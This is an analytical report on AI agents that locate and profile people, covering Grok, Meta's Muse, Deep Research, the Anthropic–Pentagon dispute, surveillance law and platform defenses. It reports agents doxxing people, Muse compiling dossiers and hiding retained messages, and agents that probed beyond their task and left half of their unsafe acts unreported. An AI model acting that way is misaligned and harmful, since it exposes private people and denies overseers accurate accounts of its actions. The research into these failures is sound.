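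The reporters' screenshots show that Grok credited at least some of the home addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. Those addresses probably came from web pages rather than the model's memory, which would also tend to be out of date for anyone who had moved since its training. The addresses were already for sale, but Grok saved the user the work of finding a broker and picking out the right person.

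The test measured how often Grok was right. Sherman doesn't say how many addresses were wrong, and a wrong address could send an angry visitor to a stranger's home.

Early in 2026, Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. According to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, she told Grok on X that her legal name had become public only after the chatbot "doxxed" her. She added that other AI scrapers, which copy web pages automatically, had since spread her information across the internet.

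CyberScoop doesn't say what the user asked or where Grok got the name. The name may already have appeared on an obscure page that nobody had connected with her stage name. In that case Grok revealed nothing strictly secret, but she lost the protection of the name being hard to link to her. Once other sites had copied the name, blocking Grok's answer could no longer protect her.

Neither account includes a reply from xAI.

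### Chatbots that refuse and then give directions

Sherman asked four other chatbots whether they could provide someone's home address. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI all refused, at least at first. Sherman didn't name anyone, so the refusals are weaker evidence than the Grok test and don't show what the chatbots would have done with a real name.

But Gemini and ChatGPT did explain where else people's addresses can be found. Both described public records and commercial services and warned that using an address to stalk or threaten someone is illegal. Gemini named several data brokers without being asked. ChatGPT at first described brokers only in general terms, but listed ten by name when Sherman asked.

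Sherman considers ChatGPT's first answer slightly better because it left the user with one more step. That step is small, and Sherman acknowledges that anyone could learn about brokers from an ordinary search engine. A chatbot mainly makes the instructions easier to find and follow. Even if it refused every such request, people could still use the brokers' websites.

Sherman therefore also criticizes AI companies for lobbying to be free to copy any "publicly available" data to train their models. Data brokers depend on the same freedom to digitize public records. Sherman objects that a broker's customer can look someone up with only a name and perhaps an approximate age, without a trip to a government office, which is much the same reason the Supreme Court gave about rap sheets.

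Sherman hopes that chatbot companies will stop giving out addresses and directions, but he doesn't expect their lobbying to change, because their business depends on copying data. That lobbying is only indirectly connected to any particular attack, however, since data brokers were selling addresses long before chatbots existed.

### Muse and strangers' posts

On September 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book trips and shop for its user. By early October, people had downloaded it more than 5 million times, according to *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026). Muse raises two separate privacy problems. It can search for information about strangers, and it can read the private accounts its user connects to it.

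Journalists at the investigative outlet Hunterbrook spent two days testing the first ability. Antipov reports that they asked Muse to find members of various groups, many of whom could be in danger if someone listed them:

- undocumented immigrants, and agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency
- transgender teachers in public schools
- poll workers
- Iranian dissidents
- military families preparing to move
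- women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them

Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It drew on posts, comments, profile descriptions and usernames from Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It sometimes also searched the web and found an account holder's full name or employer.

The journalists also tested Muse on little-known and pseudonymous accounts. It named one person whose identity news outlets had withheld for fear of harassment, connected several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner, and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person.

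These are individual successes, so they don't give a rate like the ones Lermen and colleagues measured on Hacker News. The figure of 10 to 100 counts the accounts Muse returned, whether or not their owners belonged to the group. Someone Muse wrongly lists as an immigration agent could face the same threats as a real agent.

Most of the people on these lists chose to post the facts Muse used. But a woman who mentions abortion pills in a comment thread may expect only the other people in the thread to read her comment, and Muse can put it on a list for someone who has never heard of her.

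Other companies' assistants can't easily search posts on Facebook and Instagram, because Meta offers no general tool for doing so. Meta therefore has most of the power to limit this kind of search. Nobody has comparable control over web searches by an open-weight agent.

Meta's terms forbid using its AI services to violate privacy or carry out surveillance. Muse sometimes refused to make a list because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but its refusals were inconsistent, and in some cases it suggested further ways to find members of the group.

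*Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes another case, in which nobody had to ask for the information. After a woman posted a video of her daughter on Instagram, Meta's ordinary assistant, Meta AI, suggested questions that revealed personal details about her children. According to the entry, these included deleted photos. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so the details should be read with some caution. If they are right, deleting a photo from a social network may not stop the network's own AI from using it.

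### Muse and its users' private accounts

Muse also collects information that no web search would find. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions that users can open through the app's file browser. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The notes cover how the user met each person, what interests they share and what they have argued about.

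*Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026), citing a report in WIRED, describes an instruction to Muse that calls for a "page for every person in the user's life". Several friends' agents can therefore each have a page about someone who has never installed Muse.

A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute TIME's findings. The company said Muse remembers information about others "that you choose to share" to be a helpful assistant. It also said users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. According to Meta, each user's data stays on a separate virtual machine and doesn't reach its advertising system or other people's agents. Muse does send Meta general lessons about what works with users, after removing names and other identifying details.

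Only the user has these controls. A friend who sent the user a confidential email can't decide whether Muse reads it, and may not know that it has. The user's control is also limited, because a message can stay visible in the chat after Muse has "forgotten" the message's contents, and Muse is instructed not to mention this.

A human assistant with access to someone's inbox would also learn about their friends, but Muse keeps a written record that someone else might obtain. If an abusive partner used Muse, the agent would regularly update a page about the person they are abusing. The findings about Muse's instructions include no report of such a case, but the design would allow it.

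Security failures could expose the same records to outsiders. In September, an outside researcher found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to another user's virtual machine and the emails and files stored there. Antipov writes that Meta rated the flaw third on a five-level severity scale and strengthened the app's security warnings. Wilkins cites a 404 Media report that engineers rushed to fix a serious flaw just before the launch.

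In October, Meta suspended a feature for sharing chats after sensitive documents turned up in some of them. Each shared chat had its own web address, which could appear in searchable internet records, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026). Earlier, public links exposed more than 370,000 of Grok users' conversations, as Mireshghallah and Li note. In both cases, people who had shared a chat exposed more than they probably intended, without anyone investigating them.

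Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multistate investigation into Meta's AI agent, Muse. The investigation follows reports that Muse profiled users and showed some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). The states have not yet established whether those reports are true. Meta has 30 days to answer a formal demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026).

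### An agent that started investigating unasked

A search agent can also start looking into someone when its user never wanted it to. In a trial run described in *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on GPT-5.2 to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file didn't exist. Instead of reporting this, the agent tried other addresses on the site, searched the web, found the researcher's public code repositories elsewhere and read every text file in them.

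One of those files contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account running the agent, and OpenAI notified the billing contact. The matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. The agent had read only public files, and the website's owner had done nothing unusual by storing them.

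Jha and colleagues then studied how often agents behave unsafely when they meet an ordinary error, such as a missing file or a blocked page. They simulated such errors in 2,000 runs and found at least one unsafe act of medium or high severity in 1,297 (65%). Many of these acts were unrelated to investigating people, such as changing a computer's security settings. In half of these cases, the agent didn't tell the user what it had done.

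The closest match to the trial run was a test in which the agent had to open a missing file on a named researcher's site. The team used copies of ten real researchers' pages but left the rest of the internet open. Four agent programs ran the same model, GPT-5, 120 times each:

| Agent program | Runs with excessive web searching or probing | Runs with unauthorized contact with others |
|---|---|---|
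| Claw Code | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | 18 | 40 |
| Magentic-One | 49 | 8 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 83 | 65 |

A language model classified the runs. Its labels also covered acts that an agent only planned or attempted, so some of these runs may not include a completed search or message. The emails were simulated.

The large differences between programs suggest that developers can reduce this behavior without changing the model. The program determines which tools the model has and what instructions it gets. Asking the model to reason for longer didn't help in these experiments. Telling an agent to stop and report a missing file might help, although this would also prevent some harmless recoveries, such as finding a page that has moved.

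### From exposure to recorded harm

Violent people have used data brokers for decades to find those they went on to stalk, assault or kill. Sherman writes that the victims are mostly women, and that attackers have more recently used brokers to find public officials. The danger of giving out a home address is therefore well established, but Sherman names no case in which an attacker got the address from a chatbot.

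The tests of Grok and Muse also involved no attack. Reporters made the requests, and the results show what a hostile user could have obtained. The performer, however, did lose control of her legal name, and she describes its spread to other sites. In the trial run with the missing file, the recorded consequences affected the people running the agent, who lost access to an account and had to deal with their university.

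Confirming that a stalker used a chatbot or agent to find a victim would require evidence of how the search was done. The victim usually knows only that someone has turned up at the door. The stalker's chat history might show how they found the address, but investigators would have to look for it, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home can delete the only copy. A short list of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that such cases are rare.

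Even a chat history that contained the victim's address wouldn't prove that the stalker needed the chatbot to find it. If the address was on a data broker's website, the stalker might have found it there within minutes. The evidence that AI was needed would be stronger if an agent had linked a pseudonymous account to a real name, or identified the victim among millions of users from a comment. Few attackers would have had the time or skill to do that themselves.

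## Use by governments for surveillance

A government can use the same search agents as a stalker or a recruiter, but it can also give them records that private users can't get, such as tax files and visa applications. It has the money to search for everyone in a population instead of a few suspects. Paleka and colleagues' agent cost $16 per person, and at that rate a dozen questions about each of a million people would cost $16 million. A government can also arrest the people it finds, deport them or refuse them visas.

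Governments hold additional records that make people easier to identify. Thees and colleagues tested an agent on phone locations. It inferred a home and a workplace, then had to search the web for someone connected to both. A tax office could search its own records instead, since they already list most people's home addresses and employers.

Governments also buy data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers resell them. *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, a report from the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes a free sample that a broker gave to Belgian journalists. The sample covered two weeks of 2025 and held about 100 million locations from one million devices, an average of 100 per device. The journalists could identify people in it, which is consistent with de Montjoye's phone data, where four points were enough to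 single out most people.

In April 2026, according to CPJ, the research group Citizen Lab reported that a US company, Penlink, sells a system that monitors the locations of hundreds of millions of people. Its customers have included Hungarian intelligence, police in El Salvador, and US military and law enforcement agencies. Penlink disputed the findings and said its suppliers obtain users' consent. Victims can rarely confirm that they were tracked this way because, unlike spyware, the system leaves no trace on their phones.

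### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026, a disagreement over whether AI should analyze such data led to a public break between Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Judge Rita Lin's March decision, *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. Anthropic later built a version for them with a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, apparently without objection from the Department.

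In the fall of 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to all of them except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The surveillance dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about purchased data. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, citing The New York Times, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed chatbot queries, search histories and credit card transactions. The Times also reported that Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has its own legal procedures. Anthropic wanted a binding promise only about the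 commercial data.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant (Amodei, 2026). He said powerful AI could combine such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone, automatically and for huge numbers of people at once. He argued that if such surveillance is legal, that is only because the law hasn't kept up with AI.

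This is the aggregation argument that the Supreme Court accepted for rap sheets, and the studies of dossiers and location traces support the technical part of it. Anthropic also had a practical worry, according to Lin's ruling, that Claude might retrieve much more information than intended and so accidentally break civil liberties laws. Ko and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, since Claude often linked a person's records without being asked to identify anyone.

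The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded to Anthropic's fears by saying the Department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected mainly to a private company deciding how the military could use a product it had bought. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

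The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". If the term doesn't cover buying and analyzing location records, Parnell's denial was consistent with the request The New York Times described. Anthropic's exception would then have ruled out something the Department considered lawful and wanted to do.

The objection to a company veto still has some merit. Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives, and a vague contract term could leave a commander unsure whether the software would work in an emergency. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to the best of its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected any government mission.

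On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to The Spokesman-Review, Senator Ron Wyden then asked Anthropic and three of its rivals whether they prohibit government customers from analyzing commercial data such as location and browsing records.

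### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March. On August 27 she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other law, voting two to one on September 25 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Department's supply chain. The majority held that the Department "had ample support" for seeing Claude's continued use as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

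On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Lin wrote that it was not her court's role to decide who should set the limits on military AI. The lawsuits concern how the government treated a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't stop the Department from analyzing purchased data with another company's model. The Pentagon had used Claude to analyze intelligence through a system called Maven but has since moved to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

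### Whether compiling public facts is a search

Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but Amodei suggested that some of it is legal. Its legality depends largely on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant for a search, but not for something the courts don't consider a search.

Two older rules limit what the Fourth Amendment protects. Police may watch what people do in public, so an officer can follow a car without a warrant. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records. If each observation is lawful under these rules, a thousand of them would seem to be lawful too.

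Under the *mosaic theory*, however, collecting many individually observable facts can be a search even if collecting any one of them is not. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., adopted the theory in 2010, in the case of a nightclub owner whose car police had tracked by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that a stranger might have seen one of his trips but would not have seen them all, and that a month of trips reveals habits that one trip does not. The judges cited the Supreme Court's ruling on rap sheets.

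When the case reached the Supreme Court as United States v. Jones in 2012, the justices agreed that police had conducted a search. The majority reasoned that it was a search because officers had physically attached a device to the car, but five justices, in separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking could violate a person's privacy even without such contact. Justice Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". A month of constant surveillance had required a team of officers, so police rarely attempted it.

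The Court went further in Carpenter v. United States (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations, 12,898 points, from phone companies without a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, even though the companies held the records. It reasoned that people can hardly avoid creating such records, and that police can use the records to look back through someone's past movements cheaply.

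Purchased data may still fall outside the Carpenter ruling. In that case, the FBI had used court orders to make phone companies hand over their records, whereas data brokers sell theirs willingly, including to private customers. App users have also usually agreed to share their location. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read Carpenter as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. The Supreme Court called its decision narrow and said it did not consider collection for national security.

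The opposing argument is that buying location data reveals the same movements as getting it through a court order, so it shouldn't matter which one a government uses. Consent is also a weak justification when the user only wanted a weather forecast. CPJ reports that one of the German journalists who investigated the trade found his own movements in a broker's sample because he had let a weather app track him.

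Public posts are harder to protect than location records because the author chose to publish them. The mosaic theory could still cover a dossier made from them, but a judge would have to decide how many facts turn lawful reading into a Fourth Amendment search. Carpenter settled only that seven days of phone locations were enough. A threshold in days is little help with a search agent, which can collect ten years of someone's posts in minutes.

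### Intelligence agencies and secrecy

Outsiders know little about how intelligence agencies use these abilities. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the British campaign group Privacy International on November 3, 2026, draws on leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. It concludes that agencies appear to be using AI to gather and interpret vast amounts of public and private data. The tools can likely map relationships, track and predict people's movements, and identify intelligence targets.

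The group uses the words "appear" and "likely", and the official statements it quotes are even vaguer. The heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote in 2024 that AI helps their agencies with summaries, ideas and finding key information "in a sea of data". That could describe a search agent investigating thousands of people or a program that sorts reports for an analyst.

Privacy International also found that the UK exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules, and suspects that most other countries do the same. Secrecy causes practical as well as legal harm, because people can't correct mistakes in an intelligence file they don't know exists.

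### Police, immigration and banned accounts

404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* draws on records requests to describe Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Police departments near the Mexican border paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Overwatch uses fake personas to talk to suspects on social media and by text message and collect intelligence on them. The suspects included alleged traffickers as well as "college protesters" and political activists.

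In early 2025, the US government reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, in a program that news reports called "Catch and Revoke". Privacy International cites the program as part of a wider effort to collect data for immigration enforcement. The administration revoked hundreds of students' visas, according to 404 Media, and many of those students had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. Neither source establishes how many revocations began with an AI system's result, or how many were based on a misread post or the wrong person's account.

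AI developers sometimes learn of governments' surveillance plans from their users' requests. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were debugging and promoting a tool to monitor social media for protests against China in Western countries. The users claimed to send the tool's findings to Chinese security services. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning another user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and others with police records.

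These reports cover only the accounts that OpenAI noticed, and banning an account may not stop the project behind it. The protest-monitoring tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so its makers could continue without OpenAI.

### Traffickers, missing people and false leads

The same abilities could help police with work that most people support. A trafficker may advertise from accounts under several names, and an agent that links those accounts could help officers find victims sooner. Volunteers who helped the FBI identify people at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, showed how useful public sources can be when a search starts from evidence of a crime.

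Mass surveillance wrongly flags many more people than searches that start with evidence against particular people. Suppose a tool flags 90% of traffickers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If police ran it on a city of a million people, 100 of them traffickers, it would flag about 90 traffickers and 10,000 other people. If they ran it only on 1,000 people named in tips, 50 of them traffickers, it would flag about 45 traffickers and 10 other people.

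| Who police search | Traffickers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the city | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| People named in tips | 45 | about 10 | 83% |

Searching the whole city finds twice as many traffickers, but it puts about 1,000 times as many innocent people under suspicion. Officers would have to investigate more than 10,000 people to find the 90 traffickers.

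Deployed systems have few documented results. 404 Media found that Overwatch had not led to any known arrests by the summer of 2024. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade in location data for years, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning before it is useful.

A search for a missing person is more promising, because police already know whom they are looking for and can check a lead with a visit or a phone call. A wrong lead then wastes only a few hours. But some people reported missing have fled a violent partner, so officers who find them need to confirm that they are safe without revealing their location to the person who reported them missing.

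False leads do the most harm when officers act on them without checking. In 2020, Detroit police arrested a man at his home after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to images of a shoplifter. The officers had treated a computer's suggestion as an identification, and police could make the same mistake with a search agent, although the technology is different. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed to stop arresting people on a face-recognition result alone. A similar rule for search agents would require officers to confirm a name with evidence the agent did not supply.

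## Refusals, platform limits and laws

Anything that stops an agent from finding people also blocks some searches that most people would want to allow. For example, reporters had to ask Grok where 33 private people lived in order to show that it gave out home addresses. Journalists investigating the trade in phone location data had to identify people in a broker's sample.

Companies have ordinary reasons to investigate people, such as checking whether the seller of a business has a history of fraud. An interviewee told Communications of the ACM that collecting the data for a corporate investigation can take days or weeks, and that AI translation lets investigators work in other languages.

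Other investigators work against forced labor. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 people in this field. One discussed linking administrative and financial records, another analyzes online sources, and a third makes data tools for charities and groups that support survivors. The researchers withheld the interviewees' employers, job titles and locations because the field is so small that these details might have identified them.

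People also search for lost relatives. An adopted man looking for his birth mother might give an agent her maiden name and the town where she lived in 1985. Her violent former husband could send almost the same request. A human go-between could pass on a message without revealing her address, but a search agent normally gives its answer directly to the user.

A person may also want to know what strangers could learn about them. The programmer Willison pastes a forum user's public comments into a language model and asks it to profile them. He found the results "startlingly effective" but published only his own profile, because quoting someone else's felt invasive. The same steps work on anyone who has commented on the forum.

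### OpenAI's test of Deep Research

When OpenAI released its Deep Research agent, it warned in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that aggregating information about a person can give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of their life.

OpenAI had already trained its models to refuse requests for personal details such as a private person's home address, even if the address is online. For Deep Research, it updated its rules on personal data, created new training examples, added a blocklist and monitored for abuse. The Deep Research system card doesn't describe what the blocklist contains. OpenAI also used classifiers and filters that check the agent's output for other forbidden content, such as help with violence. It doesn't list either among its privacy protections, although an output check might catch a dossier that began with harmless-looking searches.

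OpenAI then measured how well the agent followed its personal data rules. It compared the released version with one it calls "rails free", which apparently lacked the added protections.

| Test requests | Number | Released version | "Rails free" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 55 | 96% | 69% |
| Generated by machine | 200 | 98% | 78% |

The released version broke the rules in about 6 of the 255 tests and the other version in about 61, so the protections prevented roughly nine in ten failures. If the released version's 2.4% failure rate held in practice, a user who asked separately about each of a clinic's 40 employees would get a forbidden answer for about one of them.

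These scores differ somewhat from refusal rates because following the rules can also mean answering, for example when someone asks about a senator's voting record. The card doesn't include any of the requests, so outsiders can't judge how difficult they were.

Another test in the card, which OpenAI ran to see how often the agent made things up, also gives some idea of how well it can find facts about people. On questions covering 18 categories of personal facts, Deep Research answered 86% correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. OpenAI adds that the agent sometimes gave more complete answers than the answer key, for instance by correctly listing more of a well-known person's children. OpenAI treats this as a reason to trust the agent's accuracy, but the same thoroughness could expose a private person's family.

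### Later results and current rules

OpenAI's later models did even better on its own tests. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that o3 scored 100% for avoiding unsafe answers about both "highly sensitive" and "extremely sensitive" personal data. The smaller o4-mini scored 100% and 99%, respectively.

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Deep Research with Operator, an agent that uses websites through a browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the combined agent can also connect to services such as Google Drive, where it may find personal information that no web search would return.

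*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result from an outside test. Between March and May 2026, ChatGPT's public website gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests (60%). Some replies combined a refusal with detailed instructions.

That figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would help someone find a private person. Only one of the study's seven categories dealt with profiling or locating individuals. Others covered camera networks, computer code and disinformation, and some requests could have been ordinary technical tasks. Hussain also developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT, so they don't represent what users usually ask. But the contrast with OpenAI's near-perfect scores shows how much a result depends on the choice of requests.

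The large AI companies all have written rules on privacy. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's policies that bans classifying people by their behavior or traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* gives separate guidance for agents. The table's Google and xAI entries come from policies dated December 2024 and January 2025 respectively, so the current wording may differ.

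| Company | Its rules forbid | A test of its product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gathering or sharing private information without authorization, and profiling | Deep Research followed OpenAI's rules in 96% to 98% of tests |
| Anthropic | using agents to track people without notice or consent, or to profile them by sensitive traits or personal circumstances | Claude often refused to compile profiles |
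| Google | tracking or monitoring people without consent | its deep research product refused all 30 requests |
| xAI | violating a person's privacy | Grok gave the right home address for at least 10 of 33 people |

The tests used different requests, so their results aren't a fair ranking of the companies. Still, the Grok result shows that a written rule has little effect if the product doesn't enforce it.

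Some of the rules are broader than any company is likely to enforce. Read literally, Anthropic's guidance would bar a reporter from using an agent to investigate a politician's debts, because debts are "personal circumstances". Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn users, slow their access or close their accounts. It also blocks some answers immediately, but notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

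Another Anthropic clause, which ConductAtlas recorded in March 2026, forbids violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws". That wording gives people little protection where the law doesn't restrict private searches. Anthropic has since issued a new version of the policy, dated November 12.

### What assistants refuse and what is feasible

*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, compares what consumer assistants will do with what is technically possible. In February 2026, the researchers gave Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research a person's name and asked for a profile with sources. They explained that the work was based on consent, but the assistants often refused. The paper gives no refusal rate.

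The researchers then built their own system from open-weight models and gave it only the names of ten people who had agreed to take part. The system could use public professional and institutional pages but not private accounts, leaked data or data brokers. A human analyst did the same task with no time limit.

| | Automated system | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts that were correct | 81% | 95% |
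| Known facts found | 73% | 93% |
| Profile fields with contradictions | 18% | 0% |
| Time | 1.5 hours | 4.2 hours |

About one in five of the system's facts was wrong, which made it much less reliable than the analyst. The sample was also small, and most subjects had plenty of academic or professional pages to find. Even so, a small university team could automate much of a task that leading products often declined. The team still depended on a company, because it accessed the models through OpenRouter instead of running them itself.

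The refusals also blocked some profiling that the volunteers had agreed to. Lin and colleagues struggled to recruit more volunteers, partly because people worried about how the team would collect and store their information.

### Why refusals are a weak barrier

A model can refuse a request only if it recognizes the request as harmful. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method for identifying pseudonymous users consists of tasks that look normal separately, such as summarizing profiles and ranking candidates. Recruiters also do these tasks. A provider might notice the pattern by reviewing everything one account does, but it can't see steps the user carries out elsewhere.

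The provider can't see the user's purpose. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent for a named person's address, and 50 of them intend harm. If all the requests read alike, the provider can refuse them all and turn away 950 harmless users, or answer them all and help the 50. More training can't separate the two groups when nothing in the requests distinguishes them.

Providers can, however, set different rules for different kinds of information. Revealing a home address can lead to an assault, so refusing may be worth the inconvenience to the other 950. Refusing to say who runs a company would protect few people and obstruct a lot of ordinary research.

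Consent is similarly difficult to check. A provider could verify users' identities and let them investigate only themselves, so people could check their own exposure. But people worried about privacy would have to hand over their identity documents, and this approach wouldn't help a reporter whose subject would never agree.

OpenAI's outside testers got past some refusals, and so did Lermen and colleagues. When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can enforce refusals.

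Refusals may still prevent some harm. Someone furious with a stranger may ask the chatbot already on their phone, get a refusal and give up. Few such people would build their own agent. Refusals are less likely to stop someone prepared to spend a week on the search.

### Testing for profiling before release

Paleka and colleagues want developers to test how well a model can investigate ordinary people before releasing it. Developers already run such tests for cyberattacks. For Deep Research, OpenAI tested a version without the final safety training, wrote custom software to bring out its full ability, and then rated the risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

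OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Deep Research was its first model to reach medium for cybersecurity. Privacy was not one of the four risk areas the rules covered, so a poor result on personal data could not have blocked the release under them.

A profiling test could follow Paleka and colleagues' design, with consenting volunteers and a fixed list of questions about each. At $70 per investigation, running the agent on 100 volunteers would cost $7,000. If the questions were independent, using about 1,250 in total would give a margin of error of roughly three points, compared with ten in the original trial. The test should also include people the agent can't identify, to measure how often it names the wrong person.

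Developers would need to run the test with the safeguards off, to see what a determined user might achieve, and again on the finished product, to see how much the safeguards prevent. OpenAI's privacy scores for Deep Research measured only how well the agent followed the rules, so they don't show how much it could find out about a private person.

The developer of such a test could not publish the questions without exposing the volunteers, so outsiders would have trouble checking the results. As in Paleka and colleagues' study, the dossiers would also expose the volunteers' relatives, and the people with the most to lose would probably not volunteer.

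Deciding what to do about a bad result is harder, since a developer can't remove an agent's ability to find people without making it worse at searching in general. A strict limit might therefore block most useful search agents. For example, a rule against agents that match an investigator for a tenth of the price or less would exclude the agent Paleka and colleagues built, which did so for about an eighteenth. A company that held back its agent would also lose customers to competitors that didn't.

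The results could still help a company choose safeguards, such as filters that detect finished dossiers or limits on how many private people one account can investigate. The test would matter most for open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw after release. But those developers have fewer safeguards available, so a bad result might leave them to choose between releasing the model anyway and keeping it private. The test is cheap enough to be worth running even if nobody can agree on what score should prevent a release.

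### What websites can do

Websites can make people harder to find without knowing which model a searcher uses. Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how quickly anyone can request user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They consider these measures the most effective short-term defense.

Rate limits work best against large-scale searches. If a forum let each visitor view 1,000 accounts a day, one visitor would need 89 days to copy the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in the researchers' matching test. An agent investigating one known account might need only a few dozen pages and would never reach the limit. Rate limits also don't protect data that people have already copied.

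*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that about one site in five refused an agent that identified itself as AI. Most of these sites had no published policy mentioning the refusal, and a few intermediary companies were responsible for the blocking. The refusals mostly depended on the name the agent gave, which a website can't verify, so they penalize agents that identify themselves honestly.

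On most of the affected pages, the refusal also changed the agent's answer to its user. Someone using an honest agent to check their own exposure could therefore get an incomplete answer and wrongly conclude that a page about them doesn't exist.

Limits on bulk copying also block archivists, small search engines and researchers. Lermen and colleagues needed large collections of forum posts to measure the risk to forum users. The limits don't apply to the platform itself, so they didn't stop Meta's agent, Muse, from searching Facebook and Instagram posts.

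A website can also take legal action against people who copy its pages. The main US hacking law forbids access to computers without authorization. In a 2022 case about copying public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, indicated that this law probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open. Techdirt reported in August 2026 on another ruling, in which the Ninth Circuit treated a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses a computer. A user therefore can't simply blame the agent, but a court may still have to decide whether the user or someone else is responsible.

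### European rules on public information

Constitutional limits on searches restrict governments, so protection from private searchers has to come from other laws. Different laws apply when an agent's user collects facts, compiles them into a profile, sells the profile or publishes it.

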